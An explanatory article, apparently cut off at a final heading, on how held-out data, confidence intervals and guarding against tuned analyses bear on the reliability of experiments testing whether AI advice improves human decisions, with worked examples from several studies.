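# Held-out validation and statistical reliability in experiments on human-AI decision-making

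## What does a human-AI decision experiment measure?

A human-AI decision experiment tests whether people make better decisions with help from an AI system than without it. The decisions usually have a known right answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, a borrower repaid a loan, or a hotel review is genuine. Researchers give similar cases to people who see the AI's advice and to people who do not, score everyone against the right answers, and compare the scores. They also score the AI by itself, because a hospital or bank considering an AI adviser for its staff could instead let the AI decide.

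A human-AI decision experiment produces a few percentages. Chance can shift them, and so can researchers who adjust the experiment until it shows something. To judge either risk, readers first need to know what the percentages measure.

### One experiment, step by step

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports a fairly typical experiment of this kind. The researchers recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked each of them to label 30 items. Depending on the task, each item was a hotel review to judge as truthful or fake, a satellite photograph to classify as one of ten kinds of landscape, or a picture of a bird to identify as one of ten species.

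Each task compared three versions of the experiment, called conditions, with 25 people randomly assigned to each. In the first, participants worked alone. In the second, they saw the AI's answer. In the third, they saw the AI's answer and, on 10 of the 30 items, a short note on the AI's accuracy for items of that type, such as 20% on reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

The experimenters scripted the advice instead of using a working AI, so that every participant saw the same number of errors. The scripted answers were right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 in one difficult group and 1 of 5 in another. The total was 22 of 30, or 73%, although participants were told that the AI was 90% accurate. Scripting is common. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and counted seven with a simulated AI. Scripting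 gives every participant an equally good adviser, but it also means that the experimenters choose the AI's score. If a real language model gave the advice, they would have to measure its score, which could change from one run to the next. A run is one execution of an AI system on an item, and the same model can answer the same item differently on a second run.

### Comparing the three scores

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, uses two of Cabrera's tasks to show how much results can differ under the same set-up. The figures are old and the adviser was scripted, so they don't indicate what people achieve with current systems, but they illustrate the measures clearly.

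| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Gain over people alone | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The fifth column shows whether there was augmentation, meaning that the human with AI did better than the human alone. This happened in both tasks. The last column shows whether there was complementarity, also called synergy, meaning that the human with AI did better than both the human alone and the AI alone. This happened only in the bird task. On the hotel reviews, participants would have scored higher by copying the AI's answer every time.

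Which of the two measures matters depends on whether the AI could decide by itself. As Vaccaro and colleagues point out, law, ethics or safety sometimes rules out full automation, and then augmentation is a sensible test. Where the AI could decide by itself, augmentation is too easy a test. A weak decision-maker with a strong adviser will nearly always improve, but that improvement is not a reason to keep the person in the process. Unless an experiment also scores the AI alone, researchers cannot tell whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI would by itself.

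The conclusions also depend on which conditions are compared. The "people with AI" figures in the table match Cabrera's third condition, in which people received the AI's advice and notes about its errors. The experiment was about the effect of these notes. People in this condition did better than people working alone on reviews and birds, and the differences were statistically significant. However, Cabrera and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between advice with notes and advice without them on any of the three tasks. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people did better on two tasks with an AI and notes than with neither, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the notes themselves raised overall accuracy.

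### Reliance

Experiments measure accuracy as the outcome and reliance as the behaviour that produces it. Reliance is how often a person follows the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis distinguish it from trust, an attitude that researchers mostly measure by questionnaire. A person can trust a system but ignore its advice on a given item, or follow the advice despite distrusting the system.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They leave out items on which the two agree, because researchers can't tell whether the person followed the AI or had the same idea. Measuring reliance this way requires the person's own answer before they see the advice, which 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis collected.

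An invented example shows how reliance affects accuracy. A person answers 100 yes/no items alone, sees the AI's answers, and then answers again. The person and the AI agree on 60 items and are both right on 50 of those. On each of the other 40, exactly one of them must be right. In this example the AI is right on 24 and the person on 16, so the person scores 66 alone and the AI scores 74. After seeing the AI's answers, the person keeps the 60 shared answers and switches to the AI's answer on 25 of the disputed items, 18 times correctly and 7 times wrongly. The person keeps their original answer on the other 15 and is right on 9 of them. The final score is 50 + 18 + 9 = 77, which shows complementarity because it beats both 66 and 74, and the whole gain comes from the disputed items.

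Under Guo and colleagues' definition, reliance in this example is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. Other researchers would report the agreement fraction (the share of final answers that match the AI's, 85%) or the switch fraction (the share of all answers that the person changed, 25%). All three describe the same behaviour, so a reported reliance of 60% means little unless the reader knows what the researchers divided by.

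None of the three shows whether the person followed the AI at the right moments. To measure that, researchers split reliance by whether the advice was correct. The person in the example accepted wrong advice on 7 of 16 disputed items, which is over-reliance, and rejected right advice on 6 of 24, which is under-reliance. The person followed the AI about the right number of times, on 25 disputed items when it was correct on 24, so the 13 lost points come from which items the person followed it on. Guo and colleagues separate loss due to how often people follow the AI from loss due to when they follow it, because mixing the two has produced contradictory readings. When a pair beats the person but not the AI, as on the hotel reviews, researchers who break down the errors often find that most of the loss came from accepting bad advice, even though the pair seems to have relied on the AI too little.

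The bird task had a clear case of over-reliance. The scripted AI was right on only one item in five in one of the difficult groups, which consisted of two woodpecker species. Participants who saw the AI's answer without a note did worse on those birds than participants who had no AI.

### How far chance can move a score

Every score so far is a point estimate, the single number that a study gives for an effect. A different set of 25 participants or 30 items would have produced a somewhat different number. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the average estimate over repetitions of the study.

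For a percentage of correct answers it takes one line to compute. Suppose participants get 70% right in 400 independent decisions:

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 400) ≈ 0.023, or about 2.3 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from 65.5% to 74.5%. There are other ways to compute an interval, and the choice can matter. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions, so halving it takes four times as many, 1,600. The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent. Twenty people who judge 20 items each also make 400 decisions, but a participant who is good at the task tends to be right on many items, so the real standard error is usually larger than 2.3 points.

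Because an experiment compares conditions, the relevant interval is the one around the difference between them. If a separate group scores 66% on another 400 independent decisions, the difference is 4 points, with a standard error of about 3.3 points. The interval runs from −2.5 to +10.5 points, so the result is compatible with no gain.

Cabrera and colleagues also report wide intervals. The interval for the gain from advice with notes over no AI was 6 to 22 points on the review task and 0 to 16 points on the bird task. People alone did better than the AI alone on the bird task, so the second interval is also the evidence for complementarity there, and its lower end is zero.

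The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method that produces it. If the method's assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals computed this way in repeated studies would contain the true value. It is not the probability that the true value lies between 65.5% and 74.5%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this misreading among 25 common misinterpretations of statistical results. Another is the belief that 95% of future estimates will fall inside the interval already computed. For two equally precise studies of the same quantity, the chance that the second estimate falls inside the first study's interval is 83% even under ideal conditions, because the second estimate varies too.

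An interval that includes zero does not show that there is no effect. On the satellite photographs, Cabrera and colleagues found no significant difference between the conditions. Unaided people were already right about 90% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. But each condition had about two dozen people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain or loss.

### Chance and tuning

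A confidence interval accounts only for random error, and it depends on assumptions about how the researchers behaved. One is that nobody chose the analysis, or which result to publish, based on how the results came out. Greenland and colleagues therefore call the interval a best-case measure of uncertainty.

Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical research, distinguishes imprecision, where repetitions of a study give different answers, from bias, where they give the wrong answer on average. Researchers can introduce bias by tuning the evaluation, which means adjusting tasks, prompts, thresholds, exclusions or measures after seeing results that depend on them.

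Suppose that AI advice makes no difference and people score 70% with or without it. After looking at the results, the researchers drop some participants who seem careless, but only from the condition with advice, which raises the score there to 73%. With 400 decisions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68.6% to 77.4% and still includes the true value of 70%. With 40,000 decisions and the same selective exclusions, it runs from 72.6% to 73.4% and excludes the true value. The extra data nearly eliminate random error but leave the three-point bias unchanged, so the larger study is more misleading.

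Tuning can happen in good faith, and many of the choices are reasonable. Cabrera and colleagues removed 13 people who failed an attention check, then three more, from two conditions, who had scored below 10%. The next lowest score was 35%, so these three had probably not tried. But the second exclusion was based on the same scores that the experiment was meant to compare, and it matters in a group this small. One person at 8% among 23 others who average 81% lowers the group's average by about three points, and the lower end of the bird interval was zero.

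The remedy is to separate development data from held-out data. Researchers use development data to make choices about the experiment or its analysis. Held-out data come from participants, items, conditions or AI systems that played no part in those choices, and researchers use them only to test the finding. Cabrera and colleagues used early usability studies to work out how many participants to recruit, so the data from those studies were development data. If they settled on the 10% cut-off only after seeing the scores, the main sample was also development data for that choice.

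## How can tuning an evaluation create a finding?

Experimenters have to settle dozens of details before they can compute a score, and most have several reasonable settings. Tuning any of them can turn chance variation into a finding. The table gives an example for each main choice.

| Choice | An adjustment that would make AI advice look better |
|---|---|
| Task | Report only the tasks on which people with advice did better |
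| Item difficulty | Remove easy items, on which advice cannot help |
| The AI's accuracy | Raise a scripted adviser from 73% to 85% correct because a pilot showed no gain |
| Prompts | Reword the instructions to a language model until people who read its advice score higher |
| Interface | Try several layouts and keep the one with the highest score |
| Thresholds | Show advice only when the AI is at least 80% confident, after comparing 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% |
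| Exclusion rules | Drop people who finished in under three minutes, after also trying two and four |
| Outcome measure | Report accuracy on disputed items because overall accuracy did not change |
| Stopping point | Recruit 50 more people because the difference is almost significant |

Some of these adjustments, such as making the adviser more accurate, change what people can achieve. The gain would appear again in a new sample, although the finding would apply only to advisers that accurate. Other adjustments, such as choosing an exclusion rule because it favors the desired result, don't help people, and the gain would disappear in a new sample.

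Choosing when to stop collecting data can create a finding. A difference is statistically significant at the usual level when its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, which happens 5% of the time if there is no true difference. Researchers who test after every 20% of their participants, and stop as soon as the result is significant, will find a nonexistent difference about 14% of the time.

AI systems add further choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) covers experiments in which AI agents replace human participants. Researchers choose a prompt, a model, a temperature (a setting for how random the model's output is) and a parsing rule that turns its text into an answer. Five prompts, four models, three temperatures and two parsing rules make 120 versions. The cost of recruiting people limits how many versions researchers can try in human studies, but another version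 with AI agents costs almost nothing. A team refining an AI adviser before showing it to anyone can also try more versions at almost no cost. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes such choices as hidden because papers often leave out the prompts and settings.

### Forking paths

Researchers can bias a result even if they run only one analysis. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that this happens whenever different data would have led the researchers to a different analysis. The paper distinguishes this from fishing, where researchers run many tests and report the best one.

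Suppose that researchers add explanations to AI advice and expect them to improve decisions. Half of the participants are novices and half are experts. The researchers could explain a change in the novices' scores by saying that explanations matter to people who lack knowledge, or a change in the experts' scores by saying that only experts know enough to use an explanation. They plot the data, see a gap among the novices, test only that group and get a significant result. They can truthfully report that they ran a single test, but they would have tested the experts if the gap had appeared there instead. Even if explanations make no difference, each group has a 5% chance of producing a significant result, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%. If the researchers would also have considered easy and hard items separately, there are four possible tests and the chance is 1 −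 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%.

Gelman and Loken argue that the logic of significance testing requires critics to consider tests the researchers never ran. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. This probability is defined over repetitions of the study, so it depends on what the researchers would have done in those repetitions.

One of their cases is a study by Petersen and colleagues (2013) of whether men's upper-body strength is related to their views on redistributing wealth, and whether the relation depends on socioeconomic status. When the researchers gave American participants the outcome questionnaire from their Danish study, the result was not significant. It became significant after they removed two questions that correlated poorly with the others. Their reason was sensible, since those questions described a European style of market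 intervention that Americans might find odd. But the researchers might not have looked for unreliable questions if the first result had been significant.

Gelman and Loken explore their own data and don't want other researchers to stop exploring theirs, but they object to taking the resulting p-value at face value. They also say that the problem is minor when true differences are large and measurements are precise. An experiment with two dozen people per condition, such as the one by Cabrera and colleagues, seldom meets both requirements.

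### An exclusion rule that favoured one condition

An exclusion rule can mislead even if the researchers chose it in advance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do worse on their own after working with an AI. In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 12 fraction problems. About half, chosen at random, had the language model GPT-5 in a sidebar and could ask it for the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

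Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. The second rule was meant to remove people who could not do fractions, but in the AI condition they could pass by asking GPT-5 for the answers. The control condition lost 43 of its 163 participants and the AI condition only 6 of 191, so the control condition lost far more of its weak participants.

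Liu and colleagues pointed out this problem themselves and ran a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first took a pretest of three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who solved none or failed an attention check. The AI could not affect who passed the pretest, because nobody had used it yet.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for exclusion | Problems solved during the experiment | Problems solved in a pretest |
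| Participants excluded (AI / control) | 3% / 26% | 12% / 13% |
| Test problems solved (AI / control) | 57% / 74% | 71% / 77% |
| Test problems skipped (AI / control) | 20% / 11% | 10% / 7% |

The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The gap in skipping shrank from 9 points to 3 and was no longer significant.

Besides the change to the exclusion rule, the control group now had a sidebar too, with worked solutions to the pretest problems, and the participants were new. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the drop came from the rule, but a rough calculation shows it could be a lot. Suppose the people excluded from the first experiment would have solved 20% of the test problems. Including them lowers the control score to about 60% and the AI score to 56%, leaving a gap of 4 points. If they would have solved 40%, the gap is 9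 points.

The finding that people solve fewer problems after losing the AI looks fairly solid, though the effect is smaller than the first experiment suggested. The difference remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at people who had solved all three pretest problems (78% against 85%). The evidence on persistence is weaker. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues found significantly more skipping only after dividing the AI group by how people said they had used the AI. Those who mostly asked for answers skipped 13% of the test problems, against 7% in the control group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may not be an effect of the AI, because these people chose to use it that way. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the overall difference in skipping was significant (8% against 1%), but the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds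 as a skip.

### Picking the best of several conditions

Suppose that researchers test ten interfaces that are all equally good, so that people's true score is 70% with each. Every estimate rests on 400 independent decisions and has a standard error of 2.3 points. Each estimate is then approximately

estimate = 70 + 2.3 × Z,

where Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the researchers report the interface with the highest score, they report 70 plus 2.3 times the largest of ten draws. A single draw is 0 on average, but the largest of ten is nearly always positive.

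Its average follows from the probability that one draw falls below some value z, written Φ(z). The probability that all k draws fall below z is Φ(z)ᵏ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest draw, and averaging z over that density gives

average of the largest draw = ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ dz,

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. A computer can evaluate the integral for any k.

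| Conditions compared (k) | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.3 |

If ten identical interfaces each have a true score of 70%, the highest-scoring one will score about 73.5% on average. If researchers compare it with a control condition whose true score is also 70%, a significant gain requires a difference of about 6.4 points. An interface chosen in advance has a 2.5% chance of reaching that difference by luck, while the highest-scoring of the ten has a chance of about 14%.

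*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in business decisions, where people choose the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed on average. The bias is smaller when the options really differ, because the chosen option is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler confirmed this pattern in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which corrected an error in their simulations. If two interfaces are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2.3 points, the winner's score is 1.3 points too high on average. If one interface is truly 4.6 points better, the winner's score is only 0.5 points too high on average. The bias is also smaller than in the table when all conditions share the same participants or items, because some of the error then shifts every score equally.

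A fresh sample removes the bias. If the researchers test the winning interface on 400 new decisions, the new estimate is 70 + 2.3 × Z′, where Z′ is a new draw. The luck that made this interface win does not affect Z′, which averages 0, so the new estimate averages 70. The researchers have to report the new estimate by itself, because pooling the two samples equally would keep half of the bias, about 1.8 points.

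### Choosing items on which people or the AI did badly

Researchers often want difficult items, because advice can't improve a score that is already near 100%. They may run a pilot and keep the items that people got wrong. Some of these items are truly difficult, but others scored low by chance, and their scores will rise the next time without any intervention, an effect called regression to the mean.

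In an extreme case, a pilot has 100 equally difficult items, and ten people judge each one with a 70% chance of being right. By chance, about 15 of the items will have five or fewer correct answers, and the average score on them will be about 46%. If the researchers keep only these items and give them to new participants with useless AI advice, the new participants will score about 70%. Compared with the pilot, the advice will seem to have added about 24 points.

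Real items differ in difficulty, so the rebound is usually smaller. If half of the variation in pilot scores reflects real differences between items, the expected score on the selected items is about halfway between 46% and 70%, or 58%. The apparent gain is still 12 points. Measuring unaided people again on the selected items, at the same time as people with advice, removes this bias from the comparison because the rebound raises both groups' scores equally.

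The AI's score also needs to come from data that were not used to select the items. Suppose that researchers want to see whether people can catch a language model's errors, so they select items that the model answered wrongly in one run. The model's score on these items in that run is 0% by construction, but it can answer some of them correctly in a second run. Using the first run would therefore understate the AI-alone score, and the researchers could find complementarity where there is none. They can avoid this by running the model again after selecting the items. If participants will see the original wrong advice, the AI-alone baseline is the score of that advice, and the experiment tests performance on a deliberately difficult set of items.

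### Small studies exaggerate

Researchers or journals can also select among whole studies by publishing mainly statistically significant results. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure the resulting overestimation with an exaggeration ratio, the average size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect.

One study claimed that attractive parents have more daughters. It reported a difference of 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.3. Earlier research on birth ratios suggested that any true difference was well under 1 point. With that standard error, an estimate is significant only if it is more than 6.5 points from zero in either direction. Even if the true difference were a full point, every significant estimate would be at least 6.5 times the true size, and the average one would be 8 times the true size. A significant estimate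 would also have a 19% chance of having the wrong sign.

The standard error in that example equals the one for two groups of 400 independent decisions. A more plausible benefit from AI advice might be 4 points. An experiment with this standard error would detect that benefit as significant only about 23% of the time, and the significant estimates would average about 8.4 points, twice the true effect. The exaggeration nearly disappears in larger studies. When the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, a study has an 80% chance of a significant result, and Gelman and Carlin calculate that significant estimates average 1.12 times the true effect.

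A stricter significance threshold reduces false positives but does not solve this problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for novel causal claims. With a standard error of 3.3 points, an estimate must then exceed about 9.3 points to be significant, so a true gain of 4 points would reach significance less often, and the significant estimates would exaggerate it more.

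Researchers disagree about how to use these calculations. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he recommends the tools to others but would not usually use them himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, since Gelman and Carlin's 2014 article urges researchers to make the calculation both before and after collecting data. The arithmetic is valid regardless of this disagreement, but it requires a guess at the true effect. Gelman and Carlin say this guess is the hardest part and should come from outside the study, because an exaggerated estimate would make the study look more reliable than it is.

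### Why a held-out set wears out

Held-out data protect against this only until researchers use them to make choices. If researchers test ten interfaces on the same held-out participants and keep the one that scores highest, they are again picking the best of ten, and its score is again about 3.5 points too high.

Reusing held-out data can mislead much more when each choice depends on earlier results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 development cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label, so no rule could predict the labels of new cases with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst found attributes that correlated with the label in the development data, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the held-out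 data, and combined the 500 strongest into one rule. The rule scored over 63% on both sets. Each attribute had a slight chance correlation with the held-out labels, and combining 500 of them produced a much stronger one. An experimenter takes the same risk by checking every small change to an interface against the same held-out participants and keeping each change that passes.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout to prevent this. Researchers can use all the development data, but only a program can access the held-out data. Suppose the researchers set a threshold of 4 points and a budget of three.

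1. The researchers submit a version of the experiment or analysis. The program computes its score on the development data and on the held-out data.
2. The program compares the gap between the scores with the threshold, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, the program returns the development score. For a version with 74% on the development data and 72% on the held-out data, it will probably answer 74%. The researchers learn only that the two scores roughly agree.
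4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the held-out score with some noise added. For a version with 78% and 70%, it might answer 70.6%. It then reduces the budget from three to two and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise prevents researchers from working out the held-out data by submitting many slightly different versions. The budget counts only the answers that reveal a held-out score, so researchers whose development scores stay close to their held-out scores can ask many more questions than the number budgeted. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the pure-noise experiment with this method, the analyst no longer overfitted the held-out set.

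The method has two drawbacks for experiments with people. An answer can be wrong by about as much as the threshold, so a threshold of 4 points is little use to someone looking for a 4-point gain. The mathematical guarantee also needs very large samples. The formula that Dwork and colleagues prove requires about 1.1 million held-out cases for 20 questions, a budget of one, a tolerance of 10 points and a 5% chance of failure. Their simulation worked with 10,000 cases and less noise than the proof requires, but the guarantee doesn't apply under those conditions.

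An experimenter could use the reusable holdout when held-out cases are plentiful, as in a large bank of items for testing versions of an AI adviser or the logs of a platform where very many people make decisions. The cases have to be independent, so 30 decisions by one person do not count as 30 cases. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related method that returns only yes or no and can test a wider range of hypotheses. With a few hundred held-out participants, using them once and recruiting new people for the next test is simpler.

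### How common is the problem?

Jason Collins, who works on using AI to improve financial decisions, says he has read hundreds of experimental papers on human-AI interaction. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (2025), he reports small samples, forking paths and almost no preregistration (a dated public record of the hypotheses, design and analysis, made before the researchers see the data). He found open data for fewer than 10% of the papers he read. When he wrote to authors for data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, and most of the others never replied.

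These figures are one reader's impressions. Collins does not list the papers or say how he chose them, and he was looking for ideas to apply in finance. The field does not seem to have a systematic count, which would select papers by a fixed rule and record whether each had a preregistration and public data. His evidence on conference rules is easier to check because he quotes the policies of three major conferences for this research, CHI, NeurIPS and Intelligent User Interfaces. All three encouraged authors to share materials but did not require it.

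Missing data and missing preregistrations make it harder for readers to find out whether anyone tuned a result, but they don't show that anyone did. Collins doubts that replication will solve this problem, because many experiments depend on custom-built models and interfaces that are expensive to rebuild. His account is a good reason to check whether a given paper has a preregistration and public data, but readers can't use it to estimate what share of the published findings are false.

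## What has to be held out, and how?

Held-out data can test a claim only if they are new in the way the claim requires. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI adviser will help its own doctors next year needs to test it on new scans. A company that wants to sell the adviser to other hospitals also needs to test it with new doctors. The held-out unit is whatever is new in the test, which can be items, participants, AI systems or conditions.

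### How information leaks across a split

Suppose people and an AI each judge 70% of 100 items correctly. The AI is equally reliable on every item, but people are right 90% of the time on 50 items and 50% of the time on the other 50. Researchers use one group of participants to learn which items people find easy, and write a rule that gives those items to people and the rest to the AI. They then test the rule on a second group. It scores (90 + 70) / 2 = 80%, ten points more than people or the AI alone.

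The gain is real for these 100 items, and a third group of participants would show it again. But the rule is only a list of these items, so the researchers would have to guess who should judge a new one, and the score would fall back to 70%. Information about the items leaked into the test because the same items were on both sides of the split.

Reusing people causes the same problem. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, half of the participants are right 90% of the time, and the other half 50%. Researchers can use everyone's first 20 decisions to work out whose judgment to prefer to the AI's, and this rule will score 80% on everyone's next 20 decisions. That result applies to people with a track record, which a new employee doesn't have.

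A random split of individual decisions leaks both kinds of information. Suppose 20 people judge the same 20 items, making 400 decisions, and the researchers put a random 60% into the development data. Each person and each item then has about 12 decisions in the development data and 8 in the test data. The test data therefore contains only new pairings of people and items that already appear in the development data.

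To hold out both people and items, the researchers could develop the rule on 12 people and 12 items and test it on the other 8 people and 8 items. This leaves 144 decisions for development and only 64 for the test. The remaining 192 pair a development person with a test item or the reverse, so the researchers can't use them for either purpose. Researchers who plan to hold out both should give the two groups of people different items from the start, so that they don't collect decisions they can't use.

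### What each held-out unit tests

New items test whether a finding depends on the particular scans or questions in the development data. They do not test whether it holds for other people or, if they come from the same source, for other kinds of item. Held-out items may also have been in the AI's training data. A language model trained on a public set of questions will score too high on them, however carefully the researchers split the set.

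Testing new participants shows whether the finding depends on the habits of the people who took part in development. A second group from the same recruitment website can rule out that dependence, but it does not show how doctors or loan officers would behave. If the second group judges the same items as the first, the result may also be specific to those items.

To claim that AI advice in general has some effect, researchers need to test AI systems that played no part in development. Running the same model again doesn't test a new system, because the second run has the same training and most of the same weaknesses. The number of new systems also matters, because a test with 1,000 participants and two new systems has a large sample of people but a very small sample of AI systems.

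The most demanding way to test an explanation is to use the results from some conditions of an experiment to predict the result in a condition that nobody has tried. Retesting the interface that performed best on new people checks whether it still works, but doesn't test the explanation of why it works. A correct prediction in a new condition doesn't show that the explanation holds for other tasks or AI systems.

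### A 40/60 split in practice

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether a rule that chose between people's answers and an AI's could beat the AI alone. They took 1,586 questions from eight existing sets, on tasks such as looking up facts, understanding long texts and spotting deceptive AI assistants. They left out a ninth set because the AI answered 98% of it correctly. They had the language model GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times and used its most common answer. Three to five participants also answered each question, and the main analysis used their majority answer. The AI and the participants also stated how confident they were.

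The researchers compared three routing rules:

- **One threshold:** use the AI's answer if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise the people's answer.
- **Two thresholds:** use the people's answer if their confidence is above one threshold and the AI's is below another.
- **Threshold and comparison:** use the people's answer only if the AI's confidence is below a threshold and no higher than theirs.

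The thresholds were fitted on 40% of the items (634), and accuracy was reported on the other 60% (952). The split was necessary because a few settings will do well by chance when there are many to choose from. The two-threshold rule alone had 10,201 possible settings for each group of questions, and some groups had fewer than 60 items for fitting.

On the 952 test items, people scored 49.9%, the AI 68.9% and the best hybrid 69.3%. The hybrid answered 660 items correctly, four more than the AI, a gain of 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues report that the hybrid assigned people nine items that only they had answered correctly. Since the net gain was four, it must also have assigned them five that only the AI had answered correctly. The hybrid and the AI therefore differ in correctness on 14 items, and the standard error of the difference is about √14 ≈ 3.7 items. The 95% confidence interval for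 the gain runs from roughly −0.3 to +1.2 points, so the result is compatible with the hybrid being slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

The net gain consists of three fact-lookup questions and one question from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correct answer to every GPQA question was the first option on the screen. Participants chose the first option 38% of the time on these questions and 21% of the time on other multiple-choice questions, but we can't tell from the data whether they knew the answer or tended to pick the first option. Splitting the data doesn't solve this problem, because the correct answer comes first in both parts of the split.

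#### Did the test results influence the choice of rule?

The main results table in the paper shows only the best of the three rules for each condition, and this is always the rule with the highest test score. For unassisted people, the table lists two rules as joint best, and these tied at 69.3% on the test items. Xu and colleagues don't describe choosing the rules on the 634 fitting items, and they almost certainly chose them after seeing the test results.

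The bias from picking the best of several conditions is tiny here. All the rules left 93–99% of the items to the AI, so for unassisted people the best and worst rules differed by about one item. Even the best single threshold found by searching the test items themselves reached only 69.5%.

The choice matters more in the second part of the study. Xu and colleagues selected 191 items on which the AI had low confidence, refitted the rules on 69 of them and tested the rules on the other 122. The AI answered 46 of the 122 correctly. The hybrids of the AI and unassisted people scored as follows.

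| Routing rule | Correct out of 122 | Difference from the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 49 | +3 items |
| Two thresholds | 44 | −2 items |
| Threshold and comparison | 51 | +5 items |

The best rule gained 4.1 percentage points and the average rule 1.6. A reader who sees only the best result would therefore expect more than twice the gain that a rule chosen in advance would give on average.

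The two-threshold rule shows why the test items were worth holding out. The researchers had only about 13 items from the three deception sets to fit it on. On the 17 deception items in the test, the hybrid's scores equal the people's in all three sets, so the fitted rule apparently assigned every item to people. The hybrid answered 9 of the 17 correctly, compared with 14 for the AI. The researchers had picked the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on the fitting items, so without held-out items they would have seen only that favorable result.

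The 952 test items were also development data for the choice of how to convert stated confidence into probabilities, because Xu and colleagues compared several methods by their scores on those items. The effect is probably small, since the scores measured the quality of the probabilities and not the accuracy of the hybrid.

The researchers split the questions, not the participants. Each participant answered about 18 questions, so nearly everyone must also have contributed to both the fitting and the test. Little information about individuals could leak, because the researchers fitted one confidence curve for everybody. The study tests the rules on new questions, with the same group of participants and the same AI.

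#### Why two analyses of the same items disagreed

Xu and colleagues analyzed the 122 low-confidence items with two statistical models. They found no significant differences between conditions when they modeled the majority answer to each item. When they modeled each participant's answer separately, they found that all the hybrids did significantly better than the AI. The hybrid of the AI and unassisted people had 2.62 times the AI's odds of being right, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.63 to 4.21. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong.

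The two models estimate slightly different things, since the majority of three people is more accurate than one person, but they probably disagree mainly because of the number of rows. The individual-level data have 366 rows per condition, three for each item. The AI gave only one final answer per item, so those rows apparently repeat it three times. The individual-level model allowed difficulty to vary between items, but not the hybrid's advantage. It therefore treated three rows about one item as more evidence about that advantage than they were, which makes an interval too narrow.

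The size of the effect is also puzzling. The AI was right on 37.7% of the items, or odds of 0.61. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.62 gives odds of 1.59, or 61% correct. But in the individual-level results for the three routing rules, the hybrid scored only 38.5% to 39.3%. Some discrepancy is normal, because the model compares conditions on the same item, which produces larger odds ratios than overall averages do when items differ greatly in difficulty. That the same model shows almost no difference between the AI and people alone (an odds ratio of 1.03) is harder to explain, because the AI scored nine points higher. Xu and colleagues also tried a fourth rule, which used the answer from the more confident side. They don't report its overall accuracy or say which rule supplied the answers for the models.

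The significant result is therefore weak evidence that the hybrids would do better on new items. The majority-vote model's intervals are too wide to rule this out. For example, the odds ratio for the hybrid compared with people alone was 1.71, with an interval from 0.83 to 3.55.

#### The split used up the planned sample

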